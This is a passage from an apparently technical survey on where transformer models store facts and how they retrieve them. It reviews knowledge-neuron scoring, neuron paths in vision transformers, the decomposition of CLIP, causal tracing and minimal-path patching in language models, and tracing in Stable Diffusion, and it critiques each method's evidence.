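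A test on sentences from the web depends less on the scores. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the attribute (with the attribute hidden), and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence calling Dublin the country's capital and largest city, and weakly to one that only praised the city.

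### Facts or word patterns

A 29% reduction is relative, so an answer that starts with a probability of 90% would still have about 64% and would usually remain the model's first choice. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) based part of their objection in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* on the fact that changing an answer's probability may not change which answer the model gives.

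They applied the same scoring method to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which BERT has to choose between "those" and "that". The method identified the same neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". It identified another for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% of pairings with "that". Both were in the upper layers, where Dai and colleagues had found most of their fact neurons. The filter for irrelevant neurons therefore does not separate fact neurons from grammatical ones, which can also score highly across many sentences.

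Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words in general, including some that the researchers had not used to find the neuron. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural one. The neuron's effect therefore seems to depend on which words often occur together rather than on a rule of grammar. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Niu and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation on facts, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

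They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The grammar neurons alone do not establish this, because grammar is also learned in training and a layer could store both grammar and facts. Which words occur together is also information learned in training. The dispute is about whether a neuron represents something about Ireland or something about the word "Ireland". The low rate of changed answers is a more serious problem for the claim that a few neurons hold a fact, because it shows that the rest of the network can usually produce the answer without them.

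### The same scoring in vision transformers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, applied Dai's formula to images, replacing the probability of the correct word with that of the correct class. For each image, they recorded which layers contained the five highest-scoring neurons. They compared a supervised ViT-B/16 with MAE-B/16, a masked autoencoder that was later fine-tuned as a classifier. Both models have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, use the same patch size and were trained on ImageNet.

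The two distributions were almost inverted, so layers with many top neurons in one model tended to have few in the other. A claim such as "ViTs store classes in their upper layers" may therefore not hold across training methods, even for models of the same design. The two kinds of training may really place class information in different layers. Alternatively, the difference may arise because the score measures sensitivity, which may vary between layers for reasons unrelated to storage. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to scoring neurons one at a time, which they argue misses how neurons in different layers work together.

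#### Scoring a path of neurons

Their alternative scores one neuron from each layer as a group. If $\bar{w}_n$ is the normal activation of the chosen neuron in layer $n$ and $F$ is the probability of the correct class, the joint attribution score for $N$ layers is

$$\text{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar{w}_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar{w}_1, \dots, \alpha \bar{w}_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha .$$

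The activations of all the chosen neurons rise from zero together. To find the path, the researchers try every neuron in the first layer and keep the one with the highest score. They then try each neuron in the second layer together with the first choice, and continue this way to the last layer. The search never revises an earlier choice, so it may miss a better combination.

The joint score differs from the path's effect on the output because the formula multiplies each neuron's activation by the sum of the gradients of all the chosen neurons, not just by its own gradient. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 1, and constant gradients of 0.1 and 0.2. Raising both from zero changes the output by $2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, but the joint score is $(2 + 1) \times (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.9$. This is how one model's average score in the table below can exceed 1, although a probability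 can't change by more than 1.

Removal tests the path more directly. The last three columns give changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Joint score of the path | Removing the most active neuron in each layer | Removing the path | Doubling the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.41 | +0.07 | −2.40 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.66 | −0.15 | −3.81 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L/32 | 1.01 | +0.16 | −5.28 | +5.02 |
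| MAE-B/16 | 0.01 | −2.80 | −26.50 | +7.28 |

In every model, removing the path reduced accuracy more than removing either the most active neurons or the neurons found by an older path method. Removing the older method's neurons reduced accuracy by 0.50 to 15.67 points. Joint scores cannot be compared between models, because MAE-B/16 has by far the lowest score but lost by far the most accuracy. The gains from doubling are not a way to improve a classifier, because the researchers used each image's correct label to choose its path.

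Images of the same class often shared neurons on their paths, and classes with related meanings used similar neurons. This is better evidence that the paths are tied to particular classes than a loss of accuracy is. But related animals also look alike, so a shared neuron might respond to fur rather than represent knowledge about the animals.

#### Keeping a few neurons and removing the rest

Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment. They used 40 images of each class to find its most frequent path neurons, then tested the model on 10 other images of that class. When they kept five of these neurons in each of 12 layers and set all other feed-forward neurons to zero, accuracy was still 54.1%. They conclude that most neurons are redundant.

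That conclusion goes too far, because they chose the surviving neurons according to the true class of each test image. Keeping only the "zebra" neurons for a zebra image gives the network information about the answer. The experiment therefore does not show that one fixed set of 60 neurons could separate a thousand classes. Accuracy also fell when they kept more neurons per layer, which would be odd if the extra neurons were only restoring missing knowledge.

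Keeping only the five most active neurons per layer gave 53.2%, almost the same result. Yet removing the single most active neuron in each layer had hardly changed the supervised models' accuracy. A group of neurons can therefore support a correct answer when few others remain, even if removing the group's most active members from the intact model barely changes its accuracy.

### Single neurons for whole objects

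Dong, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *ReMem*, removed neurons one at a time without using labels. Their main subject is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. For each neuron $h$, they measured how far the final vector of the class token moved when they set the neuron to zero, and recorded the largest relative change over all images:

$$\sigma(h) = \max_i \frac{\lVert F_i^{\,h \leftarrow 0} - F_i \rVert}{\lVert F_i \rVert} .$$

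Here $F_i$ is the normal vector for image $i$. The researchers then visualised what the ten highest-scoring neurons in a layer respond to. In an upper feed-forward layer of a ViT-Base model trained on the large version of ImageNet, the pictures showed whole objects, and many closely resembled the photograph that the neuron affected most. The researchers rarely saw whole objects in the lower layers, or in the same upper layer of the smaller ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small models.

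These results are consistent with strong models building up object knowledge in their upper layers. But they come from inspecting only ten neurons per layer, with no count of how many showed an object. Selecting neurons by their maximum score over all images also favours those that matter greatly for a single image, so these ten may be far more specialised than most neurons in the layer.

Dong and colleagues measure specialisation more systematically, using a score they call expertness. It is high when neurons and images can be sorted into groups so that each group of images mainly activates its own group of neurons. Expertness was higher in upper layers, especially in models with stronger pre-training, but it often peaked below the topmost layer.

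This specialisation makes distillation less effective. If similar images activate the same few neurons, the layer gives them similar outputs and the differences between the images shrink. The researchers reduced the weight of the feed-forward layers, most strongly near the top, and combined this with a change to the fine-tuning. Small models that learned from the adjusted ViT-Base averaged 78.3% accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 74.0% before the adjustment. If upper layers write stored class information, they should suppress individual detail in this way. But a layer can also discard detail without adding any knowledge, so the improvement doesn't establish what these layers store.

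### Splitting CLIP's output into heads and neurons

In CLIP, researchers can also measure a component's contribution without switching it off, because the final image vector is a sum of everything that the layers wrote to the class token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote it, leaving out a normalisation step, as

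$$M(I) = P z_{\text{cls}}^{0} + \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h} + \sum_{l} P m_{\text{cls}}^{l}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\, \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1} .$$

The first term is the class token's starting vector, and the last collects the feed-forward outputs. Each $c_{i,l,h}$ is the contribution that head $h$ in layer $l$ draws from token $i$. It depends on the token's vector $z_i$, the attention weight $\alpha_i$ and the head's matrix $W_{VO}$. The matrix $P$ maps every term into the space that CLIP's images and captions share, so researchers can compare a single head's contribution with a sentence's vector.

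Gandelsman and colleagues then replaced groups of terms with their averages over many images. Replacing all the feed-forward terms lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% in one model and from 70.22% to 67.04% in a smaller one. Replacing the early attention layers also made little difference, but replacing the last four lowered accuracy sharply.

To label the heads in those four layers, they collected 3,498 image descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT. For each head, they found the description whose direction accounted for the most variation in the head's output, removed that direction, and repeated the search. Accuracy was still 72.77% when they replaced each head's output with its projection onto 60 descriptions and replaced the outputs of all other components with their averages. Some heads had a clear theme, such as colours, shapes, letters or the number of objects, but many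 others had no single theme. Removing the heads associated with location made CLIP less likely to identify birds by their backgrounds.

One head specialised in geographical locations. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower, its strongest description was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most. This is closer to a fact triple than most evidence from image encoders, because the model must have learned the link between the tower and the city in training. The decomposition shows that the head delivers this information to the output, but not that the head stores it, since earlier layers may already have written the location into the tower's patches.

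#### What the feed-forward layers contribute indirectly

Gandelsman and colleagues found that the feed-forward terms have a small effect, while Vilas and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers make strong updates towards a class. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measure different things. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced only the feed-forward layers' direct contributions to the class token with their averages, and left the layers' effects on later layers intact. A neuron can therefore still write class information into a patch, and an attention head can then copy it to the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues list the omission of such indirect effects as a limitation.

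The follow-up study, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that this route does affect classification, so the heads may pass on information from feed-forward neurons.

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) analyses pairs of one neuron and one attention head, rather than either alone, in a version of CLIP built on a convolutional network with attention only at the end. This model has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so one head represents several. Adding up a neuron's effects through all heads also mixes concepts, because different heads may use the same neuron differently.

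Computing the sum does not require captions, so researchers could do it for a self-supervised encoder such as DINO. The labelling step would not work unchanged, because DINO has no text encoder to produce sentence embeddings for comparison with a head's output.

### Neurons for objects in a vision–language model

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, searched MiniGPT-4, which connects a ViT to the language model Llama-2, for neurons tied to particular objects. They searched only the language model, at the positions where it receives image tokens, so their results do not show where the ViT stores knowledge.

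The first stage removes an object from a photograph by filling in the area behind it, then keeps the neurons whose activation was clearly higher for the original picture. The second stage multiplies each remaining neuron's activation by the gradient of the score for the object's name, and keeps the neurons for which this product exceeds a threshold. This removes neurons that react to the edit but do not help produce the name. The method works only if the model names the object in the original picture and stops naming it after the edit. The thresholds for both stages were set by hand for each sample.

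Sato and Takagi then added random noise to the chosen neurons and had the model caption 90 images of 30 kinds of object. They compared their neurons with those found by two earlier methods, one from Schwettmann and colleagues and one from Pan and colleagues.

| Method | Main location of the neurons | Captions that no longer name the target | Captions of other objects that still name them |
|---|---|---|---|
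| Sato and Takagi | Middle to late layers | 77% | 70% |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Earlier layers | 75% | 37% |
| Pan and colleagues | Final layer | 37% | 74% |

The two-stage search gives the best balance, though the neurons selected by Pan's method disturb other objects slightly less. Some of the other results reflect a broken model rather than lost knowledge. Adding noise to the neurons selected by Schwettmann's method turned the caption for a bear into one repeated letter. Adding noise to those selected by Sato and Takagi's method caused a much more specific failure, in which the caption replaced the bear with "a large, dark-haired man" but kept the rocks.

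All three methods are meant to find neurons linked to visual concepts in the same model, but they find them at different depths. At least some of that difference must come from how each method defines a relevant neuron. The objects are also visible in the images, so the experiment tests the link between an appearance and a word, but not the recall of facts that the picture does not show.

### Why removal can mislead

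Removing a component can leave the predicted label unchanged because other components have the same effect. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the score for "zebra", and the score for "horse" is 2. Removing either neuron still leaves "zebra" ahead by 3 to 2, but removing both changes the label to "horse". A researcher who removed them one at a time and looked only at the label would conclude that neither matters.

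Removing a component also changes the input to later layers, which may then make up for the missing contribution or add errors of their own. Gandelsman and colleagues avoided this effect when they averaged a direct contribution, because later layers still received the original activations. Wang and colleagues set neurons to zero inside the running network, so their results include any changes in later layers. Zero can also be an unusual value for a neuron that is normally active, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual input. An average is less disruptive, but it keeps whatever the component contributes equally to every image.

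A large effect does not prove storage either. In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) selected neurons in the language half of Qwen2-VL that were important for particular kinds of input, such as images or text. Switching off 2% of the neurons lowered the model's score from 0.56 to 0.24. Removing neurons that help a model process any image will affect its answers to questions about zebras, bears and Paris, even if those neurons hold no information about any of them.

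A neuron may also pass on an answer that another part of the network retrieved. Dai and colleagues scored BERT's neurons only at the position of the blank, where the model produces its answer. If an earlier layer retrieves "Dublin" while processing the word "Ireland", and an attention head then carries it to the blank, their method will give high scores to neurons that process the answer at the blank, but it won't score the neurons that retrieved it at "Ireland".

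## Swapping activations to trace how language models recall a fact

Scoring neurons only at the blank can't show whether BERT retrieves "Dublin" there or earlier, at the word "Ireland". Activation patching can help, because it replaces the activations at a chosen token and layer with those from another run of the same model and measures how the answer changes.

### One swap on one prompt

Consider "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a capable model completes with "German", and "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which it completes with "English". A researcher could patch between the two prompts as follows:

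1. Run the model on the Merkel prompt and save the vectors of her name's tokens at every layer.
2. Start a second run on the Gates prompt.
3. When this run reaches layer 8, replace the vectors of his name with the saved vectors of hers at that layer, then let the run continue.
4. Check whether the answer is still "English".

If the answer becomes "German", Merkel's vectors at layer 8 carry enough information to produce it, even though the model had processed Gates's name up to that point. Swapping vectors from the Gates run into the Merkel run tests whether the correct answer depends on her vectors at that layer. Both prompts are about a person's mother tongue, so the swap isolates what differs between the two people. The names need the same number of tokens so that each vector has a counterpart.

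A successful swap doesn't prove that the model has already recalled the fact. Replacing the name's vectors before the first layer turns one prompt into the other, so the answer changes even though no layer has retrieved anything yet. Researchers therefore repeat the swap at many layers. If it works up to some layer and then stops, the relevant information from the name must have reached the later tokens by then.

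### Causal tracing in GPT-2

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching that they called causal tracing. Instead of a second name, they used a damaged version of the first. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, and saved its activations. They then added random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle", so that the model would probably no longer answer "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved vector, at one token and one layer. They call the resulting gain the indirect effect of that vector:

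$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}) .$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, a little under half, and this effect was a new finding. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

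Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They also tried restoring a clean vector while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that token frozen at their noisy values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. So a clean vector in a low layer helps because the feed-forward layers above it process it. This is better evidence of retrieval than the first test, which would also detect a layer that merely passes the name along.

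From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, and tested the proposal by rewriting the weights of a single layer. But the tracing results are averages, so a peak at layer 15 doesn't mean that any particular fact is stored there.

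### The staged account of recall

Causal tracing shows which vectors can restore an answer, but not when information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this movement by preventing the last token from attending to the subject in a group of layers, so that no information could pass directly from the subject to the last token in those layers. It tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly.

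Blocking attention from the last token to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

To see what the subject's vector contains by then, the researchers multiplied it by the model's output matrix and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. In the upper layers, nearly half of them also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man" they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off ten early feed-forward layers at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The measure counts loose associations as well as facts.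 The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Attention then seems to select an attribute from this mixture. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's final answer was the top-ranked token in at least one attention layer's output at the last position, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. When attention extracted the answer this way, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention layer did more than copy the most prominent token.

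For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers also found a head whose weights map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. If this reading of the weights is right, attention heads store some facts too, not just feed-forward layers. The reading is approximate because a head in the upper layers receives a heavily processed vector rather than the token's starting vector.

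*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier step that combines the tokens of a name. In the resulting account of the Merkel prompt, attention in the first layers brings "Angela" to the position of "Merkel". Early feed-forward layers then add many of her attributes to the vector there. The vector at the last token picks up the requested relation, mother tongue, and attention heads in the upper layers use this to extract "German" from the vector at "Merkel".

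### Partial contributions that add up

In this account, the last token uses the relation to select the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the selection is much less precise than this account suggests. They worked mainly with the language model Pythia-2.8B and measured how much each component directly raises or lowers the score of each word. They also split each attention head's contribution between the subject and the relation.

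They found heads that read almost entirely from the subject and promote its attributes, whether or not they fit the prompt. One such head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read almost entirely from the relation and promote many answers of the right kind, such as countries, without favouring the correct one. A third group does both. The feed-forward layers at the last token also promote many answers of the right kind.

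The correct answer wins because it is the one that both sources support. With invented numbers, the contributions for "The Colosseum is in the country of" might look like this:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only three words, the subject's contribution alone would give Italy and Rome 47% each. Adding the relation's contribution would raise Italy to 79%.

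Chughtai and colleagues replaced the relation heads' outputs with those from prompts about other subjects, and performance didn't fall on average. These heads therefore seem to contribute the type of answer without using the subject, although preliminary results suggest that this is less true in larger models. The dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring words. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) gives some support with different evidence, finding that several heads from earlier work on recall matter little on their own.

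If recall is a sum, the question "which head retrieves the fact?" may have no single answer.

### Reading an attribute with a linear map

Some of the evidence for enrichment comes from how easily researchers can decode attributes from the subject's vector. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated everything the model does between the subject's vector $s$ and its output vector $o$ with a single linear map and an offset:

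$$o \approx W_r s + b_r .$$

They estimated one $W_r$ and $b_r$ for each relation from a few examples, by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect the output. A map estimated from other people's mother tongues could then produce Merkel's from her vector. This method matched the model's own answers better than the alternatives they tested, including the same method applied to the subject's starting vector. This supports the staged account, because it suggests the early layers add something that makes the attribute easier to read.

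The approximation fails for some relations, such as the one between a company and its CEO, so the model must compute those answers in a more complicated way. By contrast, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between word forms, multiplying by a matrix works nearly as well without the offset.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear readouts at every layer and tested them on subjects left out of training. Each answer was scored by the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The average score at the best layer was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films, while random guessing over the vocabulary would score almost zero. These results show that a linear readout can extract the information, but not that the model itself retrieves it that way. A readout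 may also exploit clues in the name. For example, it could guess that somebody called Giuseppe speaks Italian even if the model stores nothing else about him.

### Which layers a single fact needs

Averages over many facts can't show whether a single fact needs one layer or several. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) therefore searched separately for the layers each fact needs at the subject's position, using two patching operations called lock and isolate.

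#### Lock: finding where processing can stop

Lock takes the vectors of "Angela Merkel" after some layer $\ell$ and copies them into every higher layer. The upper layers still process the other tokens, which can still read from her name, but the name itself no longer changes. If the model still answers "German", her name needed no processing after layer $\ell$. The researchers try the layers from the bottom up and record the first that works:

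$$\ell_{\text{attr}} = \min \{\ell : M(P \mid \text{lock at } \ell) = M(P)\} .$$

Here $M(P)$ is the model's normal answer to prompt $P$. Suppose the result for Merkel is layer 9. That layer is an upper limit, but the name may not need all the layers below it.

#### Isolate: finding which layers to keep

Isolate sends her name through only a chosen set of layers. The first receives the name's starting vectors, and each later one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. At the layers in between, the researchers insert the corresponding vectors for "Bill Gates", so any information that other tokens pick up there is about the wrong person and can't help the model answer "German".

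The search is greedy, making the longest successful jump at each step and never revising earlier ones. In the published example, feeding Merkel's starting vectors straight into layer 5 fails because the model then answers "English", but feeding them into layer 4 works. From layer 4, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. The search ends when the name needs no further processing, and the layers it has kept form what Hochman and colleagues call a minimal path. No layer on a minimal path can be dropped, but a different path may be shorter.

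They ran the search on 2,000 prompts for each of two models. The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of facts that Meng and colleagues had assembled, and all had one-token answers that the model got right.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer after which the name needs no more processing | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length, counting the starting vectors as one step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
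| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different working path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Recalling most facts took several layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single layer looks up the answer. The title's claim that retrieval is non-contiguous fits Qwen much better than LLaMA. About two-thirds of LLaMA's paths skip no layers, and the average skip is 0.7 layers, compared with 2.0 in Qwen.

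Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model stores a fact across several layers. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a layer can be necessary without storing any part of the fact. For example, one layer might combine "Angela" with "Merkel", a second might supply "German", and a third might convert it into a form that later tokens can use. They list such roles for the layers on a path. Their method also swaps whole layers, so it doesn't separate the effects of feed-forward layers from those of attention.

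#### Other routes to the same answer

To find the alternative paths, the researchers repeated the search but let it continue to the top of the network. They also joined the beginning of one path to the end of the other, which produced at least one more working path for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen. The models can therefore recall a fact through different sets of layers, at least when an experimenter forces them to.

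We don't know whether the model uses these routes in an ordinary run, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives may be leftovers from training. Part of the difference in depth comes from the search itself, which always picks the longest jump and so tends to push the computation into later layers. When the team replaced the Gates vectors in skipped layers with a copy of Merkel's most recent ones, the average path lengths changed little, but the alternative paths ended even deeper, on average at layer 17.73 in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen. The greedy search examines only a small share of the possible combinations, so there may be many more working paths than it found.

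The choice of prompts may make recall look easier than it is. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a CounterFact prompt, "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where a model can copy the answer, "Virginia", from the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* suggests that selecting prompts GPT-2 answers correctly increased the share it could answer without recall. Hochman and colleagues selected prompts in the same way, and prompts that need no recall would need very little processing at the name. Their models are larger and know more, so the problem may be smaller for them.

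#### Is the finished vector enough?

In the staged account, the last token reads the answer from an enriched subject vector. Hochman and colleagues tested whether the vector at the end of the path is sufficient by inserting it into all higher layers and using Gates's vectors for the name in all the layers below. LLaMA then failed to give the right answer in 44.50% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. Also restoring the intermediate vectors along the path would probably help. In a related test that inserted the final vector into the path's layers too, the models still failed in 34.45% and 53.20% of cases, respectively.

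The final vector is still necessary, since replacing it and everything above it with Gates's vectors changed the answer in more than 99% of cases. But information about the name often reaches other tokens before the model has finished processing the name. In about half of LLaMA's paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer on the path had to pass information about the name to later tokens. In about 15% of all paths, this happened in the first layer.

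Some of the failures may have another cause. With Gates's vectors in the lower layers, later tokens pick up information about him, which may compete with "German" even if Merkel's final vector contains everything the model needs. The noise-free check described above covered the search for paths but not this test. The failure rates are therefore good evidence that a correct final vector can't always determine the answer, but weaker evidence that the vector lacks information the model needs.

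### The attempt to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

Patching can narrow recall down to a few layers without explaining how their weights turn a name into an attribute. Nanda and colleagues tried to explain this for a deliberately simple set of facts, studying how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. For two-token names, they reduced the relevant part of the model to early attention that combines the first name with the surname, followed by five feed-forward layers and a linear readout of the sport. This reduced model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

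The lookup can't work by just adding up evidence from the two names. Suppose a neuron scores each first name and surname, adds the scores and fires above a threshold. If it fires for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, their two totals add up to more than twice the threshold. "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" contain the same four names, so their totals have the same sum, and the neuron must also fire for at least one of them. The network must therefore be able to respond to a combination of names without responding to its parts.

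The third post in the series, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tests two explanations. In the first, individual neurons detect the combination directly. For instance, a neuron could compute $f(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$, which is positive only when both names are present. Each neuron would then add everything the model knows about the athlete, and the five layers would work in parallel.

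The results contradict this explanation in several ways. Performance fell when the researchers cut the connections between the layers, so later layers depend on what earlier ones compute. They also switched off neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Neurons that mattered for one fact generally didn't matter for the others. Finally, they measured how much more strongly a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to the separate parts would predict:

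$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B) .$$

Here $E$ is the average activation, $A$ is the correct first name and $B$ is the correct surname. The result is zero if the neuron merely adds the effects of the two names, and positive if it responds to the combination. In a typical neuron that directly affected the sport, only about 23% of this excess arose in the neuron itself, and earlier layers had computed the rest.

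The second explanation is that early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later layers look up. If the early layers only scrambled names, their output should contain no readable information about the sport, but a linear readout of the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The layers also responded more strongly to the names of known athletes than to other combinations of the same names, so training had shaped them around particular people. The team ruled out the strict version of this explanation but couldn't confirm or refute a looser one.

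They did find one neuron that responds much more to baseball players than to other athletes. Switching it off raised the model's average loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

Google DeepMind's team considers the attempt mostly a failure. There may be little structure to find, because no rule connects an athlete's name to a sport, and training can store such pairs in any arrangement that works. Arora and colleagues have since found small groups of neurons that handle steps such as getting from a city to its state. Their work identifies which neurons matter, but doesn't explain how a network fits thousands of unrelated facts into the same weights.

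### How much of the staged account holds

The athlete experiments fit the idea that a model first combines the tokens of a name, but the model doesn't seem to need an explicit representation of the whole name. Hochman and colleagues inserted vectors from their paths into a separate prompt designed to make the model write out the name. They recovered the full name at some point along only 12.9% of LLaMA's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The prompt may fail to decode a name that is present, so the true share could be higher.

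The best-supported claim is that early processing at the subject makes its attributes available, with evidence from tracing, blocked attention, linear readouts and the search for minimal paths. In the language half of vision–language models, *Too Late to Recall* (2025) likewise found that early feed-forward layers matter most for recall. It is less certain that feed-forward layers play this role in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applied causal tracing to several families of models and found that early attention contributes more than feed-forward layers in models based on Qwen. The results on minimal paths contradict the narrower claim that one middle layer is enough to recall a typical fact.

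However, those results may describe a slightly different process from the one in the earlier studies. In most of the prompts that Hochman and colleagues used, the relation comes before the name, so the model can start retrieving a mother tongue while it processes "Merkel". In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to process the name before the relation. Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of word order, but few of their prompts put the name first.

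*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that early and middle layers support recall while deeper layers support reasoning. Switching off the components linked to recall lowered accuracy on recall questions by 15%, but there were only 30 such questions, so the drop amounts to four or five answers. The abstract refers to three families of models, though the experiments described in the paper use only Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the three layers consistently classified as reasoning layers are the second and third in the network, which hardly fits the claim that deeper layers support reasoning.

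Attention seems to bring the attribute to the end of the prompt, as the last stage requires, but through several overlapping contributions and sometimes before the subject's vector is complete. The last token's state also affects recall. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a small Pythia model could complete a fact as a statement but could not produce it in a list. Inserting the last token's vector from a statement of the same fact raised the success rate from zero to about 95%, and a vector from a statement about a different fact worked almost as well. Inserting the subject's vector had no effect.

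## Interventions on image generators and vision–language models

Researchers have also used activation patching on image generators and vision–language models. Both combine an image network with a text network, so an experiment can find a component that the output depends on without showing which network supplied the knowledge. Recall is clearer in generators because a prompt such as "Batman walking through a desert" doesn't describe his mask or cape, so the model has to draw them from stored knowledge.

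### How a text-to-image generator uses its prompt

Generators such as Stable Diffusion are called diffusion models. During training, their developers mix an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon .$$

The number $\alpha_t$ decreases as the step $t$ increases, so little of the image is left at the last step. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image $x_t$, the step $t$ and vectors $c$ that represent the caption, and estimates the noise $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert^2$. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each step.

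A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. In many generators, cross-attention layers let every position in the image use information from these vectors, while self-attention layers let positions in the image use information from one another. At each step, the model usually estimates the noise with and without the prompt, then amplifies the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely.

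### Tracing in U-Net generators

Early versions of Stable Diffusion remove noise with a convolutional network called a U-Net. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing to this network. They added noise to the vector for a name such as Van Gogh, so that the picture lost his style, and then restored one layer's normal activations at every denoising step. They judged each layer by how well the new picture matched the original prompt, as measured by CLIP.

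In tracing experiments on objects, styles, colours and actions, none of the U-Net's 70 layers mattered for all four. The first self-attention layer affected only style, and a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network affected only actions. Most of the other important layers were self-attention or convolutional layers, although the prompt enters through cross-attention.

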